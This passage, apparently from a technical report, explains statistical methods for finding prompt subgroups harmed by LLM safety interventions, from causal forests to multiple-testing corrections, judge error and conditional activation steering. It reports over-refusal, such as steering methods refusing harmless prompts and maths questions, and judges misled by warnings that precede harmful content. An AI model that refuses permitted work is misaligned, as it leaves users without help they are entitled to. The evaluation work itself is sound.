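Ỹ = β₁ τ̄ T̃ + β₂ (τ̂(X) − τ̄) T̃ + error

A β₁ near 1 means that the average prediction is about right, and the slope β₂ tests the predicted differences between prompts. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), a field experiment on reminding students to renew their financial aid, explains that β₂ should be close to 1 if the predicted effects are well calibrated and close to 0 if they are spurious. If a forest predicts effects of −20 and +10 points for two equal halves of the prompts, and the true effects are −10 and +5, then β₂ is 0.5, because the true difference of 15 points is half the predicted difference of 30.

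In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017), Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues recommend a second check that is easier to interpret. The evaluator grows the forest on half the data, uses it to predict effects in the other half, and sorts that other half into groups, such as fifths, by predicted effect. The evaluator then estimates each group's actual effect by comparing its conversations with and without the intervention. In a simulated example with no true effect, the forest's predictions differed clearly between groups, while the estimates from the other half of the data were closer to the truth.

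The result can depend on how the data are divided, and a researcher could try several divisions and report the most convenient one. Chernozhukov and colleagues instead repeat the whole procedure over many random divisions, take the median p-value and double it, so a median of 0.02 is reported as 0.04. Similarly, they take the median lower and upper limits of many 95% confidence intervals, which gives an interval with a guaranteed confidence level of only 90%.

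The third check doesn't require choosing a number of groups. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, rank the cases by predicted effect and compare the effect in the top share u with the average effect:

TOC(u) = effect in the top share u − average effect

TOC stands for "targeting operator characteristic". In the worked example from the first section, the intervention raised the unsafe rate by 15 points on the tenth of prompts in one dialect and lowered it by 10 points on the rest. If a forest ranked every dialect prompt above every other prompt, the results would be:

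| Top share by predicted harm | Effect in that share | TOC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +15.0 points | +22.5 |
| 20% | +2.5 | +10.0 |
| 50% | −5.0 | +2.5 |
| 100% | −7.5 | 0 |

The rank-weighted average treatment effect is a weighted average of this curve over all shares. With equal weights, it is the area under the curve (AUTOC), about 5.8 points here. A ranking unrelated to the effect would give zero. The Qini coefficient instead multiplies each value by the share u before averaging, and gives about 1.1 points. AUTOC suits a search for a small, badly harmed subgroup because it puts the most weight on the top of the ranking.

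This measure works for any ranking, so an evaluator can test whether the forest does better than a simple rule, such as starting with the prompts on which the original model was safest.

As with an interaction test, a forest can pass all three checks even when the intervention harms nobody. To establish harm, the evaluator needs to show that the effect in the group with the worst predicted effects is above zero, not just above the average.

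### What forests have found in people

Reanalyses of trials show that a causal forest can fail to find subgroups. Athey and Wager studied a lesson meant to convince students that intelligence can be developed, using data on 10,391 students in 76 schools simulated from a model of a real trial. The lesson had a large average benefit, and the forest predicted different effects for different students. But once the analysis allowed for similarities within schools, neither the calibration regression nor a comparison of students with high and low predictions found significant differences in the lesson's effect.

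Yadlowsky and colleagues also found no significant differences in effect when they reanalysed SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, two randomised trials of blood-pressure treatment. They did find robust differences for some digital advertising campaigns in a large marketing trial.

*Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* applied a causal forest to survey data from US soldiers to look for those most vulnerable to combat stress, and got a positive result. Of 1,000 soldiers who experienced high stress in Afghanistan, 96 developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 36 of the 1,542 who experienced low stress. Stress was not randomly assigned, so the researchers adjusted for 410 facts recorded before deployment. After adjustment, high stress raised the rate of PTSD by 6.3 percentage points (standard error 1.0).

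The researchers grew the forest on 60% of the soldiers and tested it on the rest. Among the fifth of soldiers with the highest predicted effects, the effect was about 11 points larger than average (standard error about 5). The AUTOC was 0.063 (standard error 0.028, p = 0.02). Among the quarter with the lowest predicted effects, high stress made almost no difference. The most vulnerable quarter had worse mental health before deployment, including more anxiety and more PTSD symptoms.

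The effect the forest found therefore varied in size but not in direction. The check on held-out soldiers makes a chance finding less likely, but those soldiers came from the same three brigades. The check also can't rule out an unrecorded difference between the soldiers who saw heavy combat and those who didn't.

The same tutorial describes a closer parallel to an intervention that harms some people. Studies of suicidal patients in emergency departments had found no average effect on later suicidal behaviour from admitting them to hospital. Ross and colleagues (2023) then identified one group of patients that admission seemed to help and another that it seemed to harm. That study was also observational, so doctors' reasons for admitting particular patients could explain part of the pattern.

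### Using a forest on model outputs

An evaluator with paired runs doesn't need the full method. As in the previous section, D is the difference between a prompt's two scores, and the evaluator can grow an ordinary regression forest with D as the outcome. The forest should still be honest. Its estimate for a new prompt is a weighted average of the observed differences:

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) Dᵢ

Wager and Athey's proofs cover honest regression forests as well as causal ones. The forests for m(x) and e(x) are unnecessary because the subtraction already removes the prompt's difficulty.

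Paired runs also give more precise estimates. If the two outcomes on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, running both versions on 1,000 prompts estimates the average effect as precisely as splitting 4,000 prompts evenly between the versions. Pairing also makes the checks simpler, because the evaluator can compare predicted differences with observed ones on fresh prompts.

The full causal forest is necessary when each user or conversation receives only one version, as in tests on live traffic and in long conversations where the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. Random assignment keeps the analysis simple. If the developer adds a safety instruction only to prompts that a filter flags as risky, comparing raw results could make the instruction look harmful. If every flagged prompt gets the instruction, the data contain no similar prompts without it, and no forest can estimate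 its effect on them.

Prompts that share a template need to be sampled as a group, like students who share a school. Athey and Wager drew whole schools for each tree instead of individual students, and checked the predictions for each student using only trees that had not drawn that student's school. An evaluator can do the same with templates, or with users who have many conversations each. Otherwise the forest may learn the quirks of a few templates and appear to predict well on prompts that are nearly copies of its training data.

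If a judge makes more errors on one group of prompts than on others, a forest will also treat those errors as effects of the intervention. Frauen and colleagues point out that adding more examples from a biased judge makes the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

### Choosing features and describing the result

A causal forest can find only subgroups defined by the features it is given. Labels such as language, dialect, topic, format and stated occupation make the results easy to describe. Software can calculate other features, such as prompt length or the number of digits. As with any subgroup, the features must be available before the model answers, which rules out response length.

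Embeddings can capture differences that nobody thought to label. But a reader can't interpret a split such as "component 17 is above 0.3", and an embedding has hundreds of components. One compromise is to grow one forest on labels and another on labels plus embeddings. If the second ranks fresh prompts much better, the labels are probably missing something important, and the evaluator can look for it by reading the prompts with the worst predictions.

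Chernozhukov and colleagues describe the groups by comparing the average characteristics of the most and least affected cases. An evaluator might learn that 60% of the prompts in the worst fifth contain code, compared with 5% in the best fifth. This doesn't show that code causes the harm, since prompts with code may also be longer and more technical.

The comparison also doesn't give a rule for deciding which prompts belong to the subgroup. To get one, the evaluator can fit a single small tree to the forest's predictions. Wager and Athey describe a similar step in earlier work by Foster and colleagues (2011), who predicted each person's outcome with and without treatment and summarised the differences with a tree. A tree with two splits might give the rule "contains code and is longer than 500 words". The evaluator should then test that rule, unchanged, on new prompts, because it covers a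 different set of prompts from the fifth that the forest ranked worst.

### The closest work on language models

Frauen and colleagues name no study that used a causal forest to find inputs harmed by a safety intervention in their 2026 overview of causal methods for developing and evaluating language models. The overview isn't exhaustive, but it covers alignment, deployment and evaluation. Its section on safety audits addresses a different problem, inferring a model's learned objective from its behaviour.

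*Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) used a causal forest to study how people's intentions to save water and energy changed after they read text from a language model. It reports calibration coefficients close to 1. The varying effects it studied were on the readers, not the model.

The closest study of models themselves measures accuracy rather than safety. In *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a causal forest to predict which prompt would work best for each question. They tested Qwen2.5-14B on maths, charts and data analysis. For maths, they ran 185 questions with each of 201 prompts, which gave 37,185 scored answers. They converted each question and prompt to an embedding of 768 numbers, then compressed these to 40 numbers per question and 15 per prompt.

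The forest's predictions were weak. Chen and colleagues scored how well the predicted order of effects matched the real order on unseen data, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Ordinary prediction | Causal forest |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Charts | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Data analysis | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The forest's small advantage probably came from subtracting each question's difficulty, which left less noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues argue instead that ordinary predictions go wrong because some prompts were tried mostly on easy questions. That can happen with logs from a deployed product, but here every question was paired with every prompt.

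Prompts chosen with the forest's help had the highest overall accuracy on all three tasks, by 0.7 to 3 points over the next best method. On maths the lead was two questions out of 300. A weak ranking can still help someone who only needs to pick a good prompt from many candidates. It would be much less useful for identifying harmed inputs, because many of the inputs it ranked worst would not be harmed. However, a forest might predict the effects of a safety intervention better, because an intervention that is either present or absent is a simpler treatment than 201 prompts.

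### Where forests fail

Small subgroups are hard to find. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 prompts, of which 1% mention a child's age, and each tree draws half the prompts. An honest tree uses only half of its draw, or 2,500 prompts, to choose the splits, and only about 25 of those mention a child's age. If the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over those 25 has a standard error of 8 points, so even a serious harm may not stand out.

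The rules for growing trees can also prevent the right split. Athey and colleagues require each split to leave some minimum fraction of the group on each side. With a minimum of 5%, a tree can't separate that 1% of prompts until earlier splits have produced a group in which they are more common. An evaluator who suspects that a rare kind of prompt matters should add more examples of it or run an interaction test on it directly.

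Adding features makes the search harder. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a result that, in the worst case, no method can reliably recover how an effect varies once the number of features grows as fast as the logarithm of the number of observations. Collecting a thousand times as many prompts raises the natural logarithm of their number by only about 7. The worst case assumes that every feature might matter, so a forest can do better when only a few do. The soldier study supports this. Its researchers grew a second forest using only the quarter of the features that best predicted PTSD itself, and it ranked soldiers about as well as the forest with all 410.

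In safety work, that kind of screening could discard a feature that barely predicts the overall unsafe rate but determines whom the intervention harms. Athey and Wager's method avoids this problem by growing a trial causal forest on all the features, then a final one on only the features that the trial forest split on reasonably often.

Trees can also miss harms that depend on a combination of features, because the software scores each split without considering the splits that could follow. In the previous section's example with short and long prompts in English and Swahili, the average effect is the same for both languages and for both lengths, so splitting on either feature scores zero apart from noise. If a tree happens to split by language anyway, splitting next by length will reveal the harm. With two features this will happen quickly, but with 200 the trees may split mostly on irrelevant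 ones.

Feature importance rankings are a poor guide to what causes the harm. The grf package ranks features by how often the trees split on them. If two features carry nearly the same information, such as a prompt's language and its alphabet, the trees divide their splits between the two, and both may look unimportant. A different random seed or a slightly different set of prompts can then change the order. A safer test is to remove a whole set of related features and check whether the forest gets worse at ranking new prompts.

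Finally, forests blur sharp differences. Wager and Athey warn that their method can "fill the valleys and flatten the peaks" of the true effect. They simulated 10,000 cases in which the effect rose steeply in one corner of the data. The forest's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time when the data had two features, but 73% of the time when it had eight features, of which only two mattered.

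In the dialect example, the true effects are +15 points on dialect prompts and −10 on the rest. If only 60% of the weight behind an estimate for a dialect prompt comes from other dialect prompts, the estimate will be 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 10 = +5 points. At 40%, the estimate will be zero even though the harm is still there. An evaluator should therefore use the forest to decide which prompts to examine, then measure the harm directly by comparing the two versions on those prompts.

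## How can a real subgroup harm be told from noise?

The unsafe rate on a suspected subgroup may appear to rise between two versions of a model even if the intervention did no harm there. The apparent rise can come from chance, the way the evaluator chose the subgroup, a judge that makes uneven errors, or a test set full of near-copies.

### How much data a subgroup needs

Suppose an evaluator scores N responses, half with the intervention and half without, and the scores have standard deviation σ. The average effect is the difference between two means of N/2 responses each, so its standard error is

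√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

Now divide the prompts into two equal subgroups. The interaction, meaning the difference between the two subgroup effects, depends on four means of N/4 responses each. Its standard error is

√[4 · σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

With two subgroups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so reaching the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times the data. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives this figure and shows that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. The interaction estimates that do reach significance are, on average, more than three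 times the true value.

The factor of 16 applies when the subgroup effects differ modestly, such as 25 points in one subgroup and 15 in the other. With effects of 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the average effect, and estimating it takes no more data than estimating the average. If the intervention helps one half of the prompts and harms the other, the interaction is more than twice the average effect, so estimating it takes even less data.

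The bigger obstacle is that a harmed subgroup may be small. If it makes up a share q of the prompts, the variance of the interaction is

(4σ²/N) · [1/q + 1/(1 − q)] = 4σ² / [N q(1 − q)]

At q = 0.1, this variance is 44.4σ²/N, so the standard error is 3.3 times that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect would take about 44 times as much data as detecting the average effect.

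In the worked example in the first section, the interaction (25 points) was also about 3.3 times the average effect (7.5 points), so detecting either one takes about the same amount of data. Milder harms are much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe rate from 10% to 25%, the evaluator needs about 100 dialect prompts, each run with and without the intervention. A rise from 10% to 13% takes about 1,800. If dialect prompts were a tenth of the test set, that would mean 18,000 prompts in total. The evaluator needs fewer prompts if they write extra dialect prompts and then weight each group by its real share when calculating the average.

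Common safety benchmarks are small even for measuring averages. Kaur calculated that AdvBench's 520 prompts give a 23% chance of detecting an intervention that halves an unsafe rate of 1%. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per version.

### Testing many subgroups

A test at the 5% level gives a false finding 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. If an intervention has the same effect on every prompt and an evaluator runs 40 independent tests for subgroup differences, the chance of at least one false finding is

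1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Even three independent subgroup tests at the 5% significance level carry a 14% chance of at least one false positive, which simulated trials in *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* confirm. The ISIS-2 aspirin trial deliberately illustrated this problem by analysing patients by star sign.

Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of making any false finding. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method works through the p-values from smallest to largest. With 40 tests, it divides the 5% level by 40 for the smallest, 39 for the next, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and finds at least as many effects.

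Other corrections limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/40, where k is its rank. That result and every result ranked before it count as findings. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

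Suppose these are the six smallest p-values from 40 subgroups, and the rest are above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.00125 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.00125 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 |
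| 6 | 0.0110 | 0.00125 | 0.00143 | 0.00750 |

Bonferroni gives two findings, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an evaluator who is listing subgroups to retest, because a false lead leads only to some extra testing. A public claim that an intervention harms speakers of some language needs one of the stricter methods, Bonferroni or Holm. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given effect takes only about twice as much data as a single uncorrected test.

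An evaluator who corrects for multiple comparisons has to count every test they ran. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to all the comparisons, including those within parts of a benchmark, so that users can't correct only for the ones they report.

In the 2026 version of *BONuS*, Li, Yang and colleagues applied false discovery control to language effects in 1,669,057 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They tested whether each of 128 models performed differently against rivals when the conversation was in German, French, Spanish, Portuguese or Italian. At a false discovery rate of 10%, a standard test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flagged 34 models, about three of which could be false positives.

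Their own method mixes the real results with simulated ones that contain no effect and hides which are which. It then narrows the list of findings until few enough simulated results remain. It flagged 40 to 47 models under most settings, but only 28 when the researchers added few simulated results. These findings concern differences between models, not the effect of an intervention. With so much data, a flagged difference may also be too small to matter.

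### Subgroups chosen by their baseline score

Some interventions are most likely to do net harm on the topics where the original model was safest, as the section on clinical trials explained. But if an evaluator identifies those topics by their test scores, an intervention with no effect can look harmful. Suppose a test covers 40 topics with 50 prompts each, and every response has a 90% chance of being safe. By luck, the best topic will typically score about 98%. If the evaluator then adds an intervention that does nothing and tests that topic again, its score will probably fall to about 90%, which looks like a harm of 8 points.

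This is regression to the mean, and it also creates false improvements. Cacioli examined 454 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly in at most two runs out of ten. Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 of them and reliably worse on none, partly because a score of zero can't fall. Questions that Llama 3 had mostly got right showed the opposite pattern.

Cacioli argues that regression to the mean can't explain why the Llama update lost ground in physics while the Qwen update lost ground in law. The argument is fair because choosing questions by subject doesn't select for lucky scores. As with single prompts, an evaluator should choose the safest topics from one set of runs and compare the two versions on fresh runs.

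### A judge whose errors differ between subgroups

Let t be the true unsafe rate. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of unsafe responses it flags, and c its specificity, the share of safe responses it passes. The rate that the judge reports is

t·s + (1 − t)(1 − c) = (1 − c) + t(s + c − 1)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this relationship to study judges that assess accuracy. If the judge is equally accurate with and without the intervention, the term 1 − c cancels, and the reported effect is the true effect multiplied by s + c − 1. A judge that is worse in Swahili than in English will therefore make the intervention look less effective in Swahili. It won't make a benefit look like a harm unless it is worse than chance.

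The sign can reverse when the intervention changes how well the judge performs:

| Case | True unsafe rate | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% → 10% | 95% | 95% | 23% → 14% |
| Swahili, same accuracy on both versions | 20% → 10% | 70% | 80% | 30% → 25% |
| Swahili, more false alarms with the intervention | 20% → 10% | 70% | 80% → 70% | 30% → 34% |
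| Swahili, more missed harms with the intervention | 20% → 30% | 70% → 30% | 80% | 30% → 23% |

In the third row, a real benefit looks like a harm. This could happen if the model began explaining why a request is dangerous and the judge misclassified the explanations as harmful content. The last row shows a real harm that looks like a benefit, as might happen if the intervention taught the model to add warnings that led the judge to rate harmful responses as safer.

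There is evidence that judges are misled in this way. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes jointly tested two models in ten languages. The most common reason the judge and human reviewers disagreed was that a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. Disagreement also varied by language, from 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu to 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean.

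*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found 100% agreement between the safety judge Qwen Guard and human labels in Korean, 86% in Bengali and 70% in Swahili. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts. The human reviewers read Korean translations, so translation errors may explain some of the gap. Judges seem more dependable when they look for something explicit. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agreed more on whether a response to a violent request was a refusal than on whether it was safe or culturally sensitive.

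An evaluator can estimate s and c from a sample of responses that people have labelled, then solve for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

t = [reported rate − (1 − c)] / (s + c − 1)

In the second row of the table, this turns the reported 25% back into (0.25 − 0.20)/0.50 = 10%. But the labels have to come from responses by each model being compared. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased that deficit to 33.0 points. A different method, which used labelled responses from each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points.

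To check for harm in Swahili, people therefore need to label Swahili responses from both versions of the model. If the judge is barely better than chance, no correction will make the result reliable, and people should score the responses instead.

### Near-duplicate prompts

As the section on interaction tests explained, prompts from the same template add less information than independent ones. The same is true of other near-copies. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) measured how closely benchmark prompts cluster, on a scale where 0.5 means the prompts are spread randomly and values near 1 mean they cluster strongly. HarmBench's standard prompts scored 0.63.

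If a test set consists of families of m similar prompts, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose a Swahili test set has 200 prompts, written as 25 versions of each of eight requests, with ρ = 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the set provides about as much information as 59 independent prompts. An apparent harm that was 2.5 standard errors from zero before the correction (p = 0.01) is only 1.4 standard errors from zero after it (p = 0.17).

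Repeated responses to the same prompt cause the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all their responses as one unit. In one of its experiments, counting the responses separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold and made the standard errors more than ten times too small.

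*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that doesn't require the evaluator to know ρ:

SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)]

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and n is the number of prompts. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts from the same family. In a before-and-after test, dᵢ is the change in prompt i's score and d̄ is the average change. If prompts in a family tend to change together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Eight families are too few for the formula to be reliable.

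### Effects no larger than those of a rewording

As the section on safety prompts showed, a change of wording alone can alter a model's answers. An evaluator can mistake this for an effect of whatever the new wording was meant to test. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1%. The difference could easily be chance, so the experiment gives no reason to think the model was especially sensitive to gender.

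They then re-examined a study's finding that two Llama models gave different medical advice when researchers changed a patient's gender or writing style. They compared each change with a paraphrase that altered about the same share of the text. Only five of 120 tests remained significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12, and all five concerned exaggerated, emotional language in the smaller model.

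Repeating the original prompt would not have been a strong enough check. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed changes larger than run-to-run noise, but in 12 of those 14 the changes were no larger than those from a paraphrase. The amount of rewording also matters. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% when the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%.

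The method can still detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues asked models to choose between "professor" and "nurse" for a short biography, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Hardly any answers changed, so counting changed answers would have made this bias look negligible.

Comparisons across languages also need a baseline. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, recommends running each task twice in the same language before comparing languages. Agreement between the agents' repeated runs was only 0.63 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, so a comparison without that baseline would have counted random variation as an effect of language.

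For a safety prompt, the natural baseline is a harmless instruction of the same length, such as one about formatting. If both instructions raise the unsafe rate on Swahili prompts by 5 points, users are still worse off, but the safety wording probably isn't the cause and rewriting it may not help. There may still be an effect even if the result doesn't exceed the baseline. Yang and colleagues point out that some paraphrases alter the meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too high, and their medical tests were small.

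### Explore, then confirm

An evaluator can search freely for harmed subgroups and still make a trustworthy claim, as long as the final test uses data that played no part in the search:

1. Set aside half of the prompts, keeping each family of similar prompts together, and search the other half with regressions, forests or close reading.
2. Write down the rule that defines each suspected subgroup, along with the outcome, the judge, the number of tests and the result that would count as harm.
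3. Apply the rule unchanged to the prompts set aside and to newly written ones, running both versions again.
4. Repeat the test on another training run or another model.

*Chiseling* (2025) describes splitting the data as an essentially assumption-free way to check a subgroup, however the researcher found it. Splitting leaves a smaller sample for the search, as *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) notes. Repeating the split many times uses the data more fully, but each split may produce a different subgroup, so the combined result doesn't describe any one of them. A single split is therefore better for a developer who needs to know whether a particular rule picks out harmed prompts.

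New prompts test a suspected subgroup harm better than the other half of the original set does. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, divided its papers in advance into one part for discovery and one for confirmation. It doesn't call the second part truly held out, because the researchers had written their data-processing code with access to all the papers and the same author could appear in both parts. For a clean test, they registered their plan and used data from the next year's conference. A safety evaluator can usually write new prompts in days.

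The evaluator also has to decide how many new prompts to write. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) bases this calculation on the effects estimated during the search. Those estimates will often be too large, because the search selected subgroups that looked extreme. Planning around the smallest harm that would matter is safer. For example, if three subgroups are tested for a rise in the unsafe rate from 10% to 20%, about 220 prompts in each give an 80% chance of detecting the rise in a given subgroup, with a one-sided Bonferroni correction.

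Repeating the test on another training run shows whether the harm comes from the intervention or from chance in a single run. Repeating it on another model instead shows how widely the harm occurs. Cacioli found almost no relationship between the questions affected by the Llama update and those affected by the Qwen update (correlation 0.11). So a harm may be real in one model even if it doesn't appear in another.

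Evaluators can follow the rules for reporting clinical trials in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. Under these rules, researchers state which subgroups they examined and which they had planned to examine, and they give the difference between subgroup effects with its confidence interval, not just a p-value.

### Rare and severe harms

All these safeguards make it harder to conclude that a harm is real, and a developer could use them as an excuse to ignore one. If an intervention made a model encourage suicide in one extra conversation per thousand, a test with a few hundred prompts would almost never find a significant difference. In medicine, *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a trend towards testing interactions at the 10% level instead of 5%, because missing a real difference may be worse than a false alarm. But a looser threshold produces more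 false alarms and still misses most rare harms.

A better answer is to report the largest harm that is plausible given the data. Suppose the unsafe rate in a subgroup of 200 prompts rises from 10% to 13%. The standard error is 3.2 points, so the rise is not significant. But "no significant harm" would be a misleading summary, because the one-sided 95% upper limit is 3 + 1.645 × 3.2 ≈ 8.2 points, so the data are also compatible with the unsafe rate nearly doubling.

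The developer can also set a maximum tolerable harm in advance and accept the intervention only if the upper confidence limit on the harm falls below it. This requires evidence that any harm is tolerable, which takes many prompts. If the intervention had no effect on an unsafe rate of 10%, the developer would need about 2,800 prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 2 percentage points. Few developers could test that many for every subgroup, so it makes sense to reserve this method for those where a failure would be most serious.

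When a test finds no unsafe responses, the upper limit on the true unsafe rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. A clean result on 50 prompts about self-harm is still consistent with an unsafe rate as high as 5.8%, and a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts with one as high as 0.57%. Kaur calculated that a model with a true unsafe rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take almost 3,000 prompts.

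For rare harms, one bad response can be more informative than a test that finds none. If the question is whether the unsafe rate is 0.1% or half that, finding one unsafe response in 520 prompts provides 1.7 times as much evidence as finding none, by Kaur's calculation. An evaluator who sees a severe failure can investigate it before any subgroup effect reaches statistical significance. They can run that prompt and close variants many times with and without the intervention, which shows whether the failure is repeatable and whether the intervention made it more likely.

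## What should be done when an intervention helps most inputs and harms some?

A developer who has confirmed that an intervention harms a subgroup can deploy it anyway, withhold it, apply it only where it helps, or retrain the model under a limit on harm. In the example from the first section, the intervention helps on the 900 ordinary prompts and does harm on the 100 dialect prompts. Withholding it leaves 190 unsafe responses, deploying it everywhere leaves 115, and applying it only to the ordinary prompts would leave 100. The last option would make nobody worse off, but it requires software that can recognise the dialect.

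### Steering that depends on the input

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, a method that steers the model on only some prompts. It uses a condition vector, which represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests, and a behaviour vector, which pushes the model to refuse. CAST compares the model's activations with the condition vector and adds the behaviour vector only if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. On Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones.

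Those harmless prompts were everyday requests, which are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It starts with harmful requests that a model had answered and adds 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours of each, written by another model. Half of the neighbours keep the structure of the request but give it an innocent purpose, and half reuse its alarming words innocently. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the steering strength to the prompt.

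| Steering method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| Same vector on every prompt | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 points |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |

A developer needs to test both general capability and refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because an intervention can damage one and barely affect the other. CAST hardly changed the MMLU score but raised refusals of these harmless prompts from about 3% to 29%. On Mistral 7B, AdaSteer lowered the MMLU score by almost 12 points, while the share of these prompts not refused fell only from 99.2% to 96.0%.

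Two papers that propose rival methods report worse failures. *AlphaSteer* (2025) found that CAST scored 0% on two maths benchmarks because its condition misclassified maths questions as harmful requests and the model refused them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that CAST's condition often failed to trigger, so toxicity fell only a little, especially in the small model Gemma 2 2B. The contrast with the *PatchBench* results suggests that CAST's performance depends heavily on how the developer sets the condition.

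Another approach is to steer every input but vary the direction. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts a model's activations for wanted and unwanted answers into two to six clusters each, then pairs the clusters. Each pair gives one steering direction, and the method picks the direction that best fits the input's activations. This addresses the problem, described earlier, that some behaviours have no single direction.

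Wang and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA. They multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing. The better version of IDEEA raised this score by an average of 34.2% over the unsteered models, compared with 17.4% for the best competing method. About half of the 34.2% comes from one of the six models, Gemma 2 2B, whose score rose from 0.279 to 0.572. On Llama 2 7B, refusals fell from 36.5% of answers to 8.1%. These results are all averages over questions, so they don't show whether IDEEA leaves fewer anti-steerable inputs than a fixed vector.

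### When recognition errors cancel the gain

Suppose a classifier flags dialect prompts in the worked example, and the developer withholds the intervention from every flagged prompt. Let s be the share of dialect prompts it flags and f the share of ordinary prompts it flags by mistake. Each correct flag prevents an average of 0.15 unsafe responses, and each false one allows 0.10 that the intervention would have prevented. The total is

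115 − 100 · s · 0.15 + 900 · f · 0.10 = 115 − 15s + 90f

With s at 90%, the result depends on the false flags:

| Ordinary prompts flagged by mistake | Unsafe, ordinary | Unsafe, dialect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 11.5 | 101.5 |
| 5% | 94.5 | 11.5 | 106 |
| 15% | 103.5 | 11.5 | 115 |
| 25% | 112.5 | 11.5 | 124 |

At a 15% false flag rate, targeting does no better overall than applying the intervention everywhere. Ordinary prompts outnumber dialect prompts nine to one, so even a fairly accurate classifier makes more false flags than correct ones. Targeting still helps dialect speakers, whose unsafe responses fall from 25 to 11.5. Whether it is worthwhile at that rate depends on how the developer weighs one group against the other.

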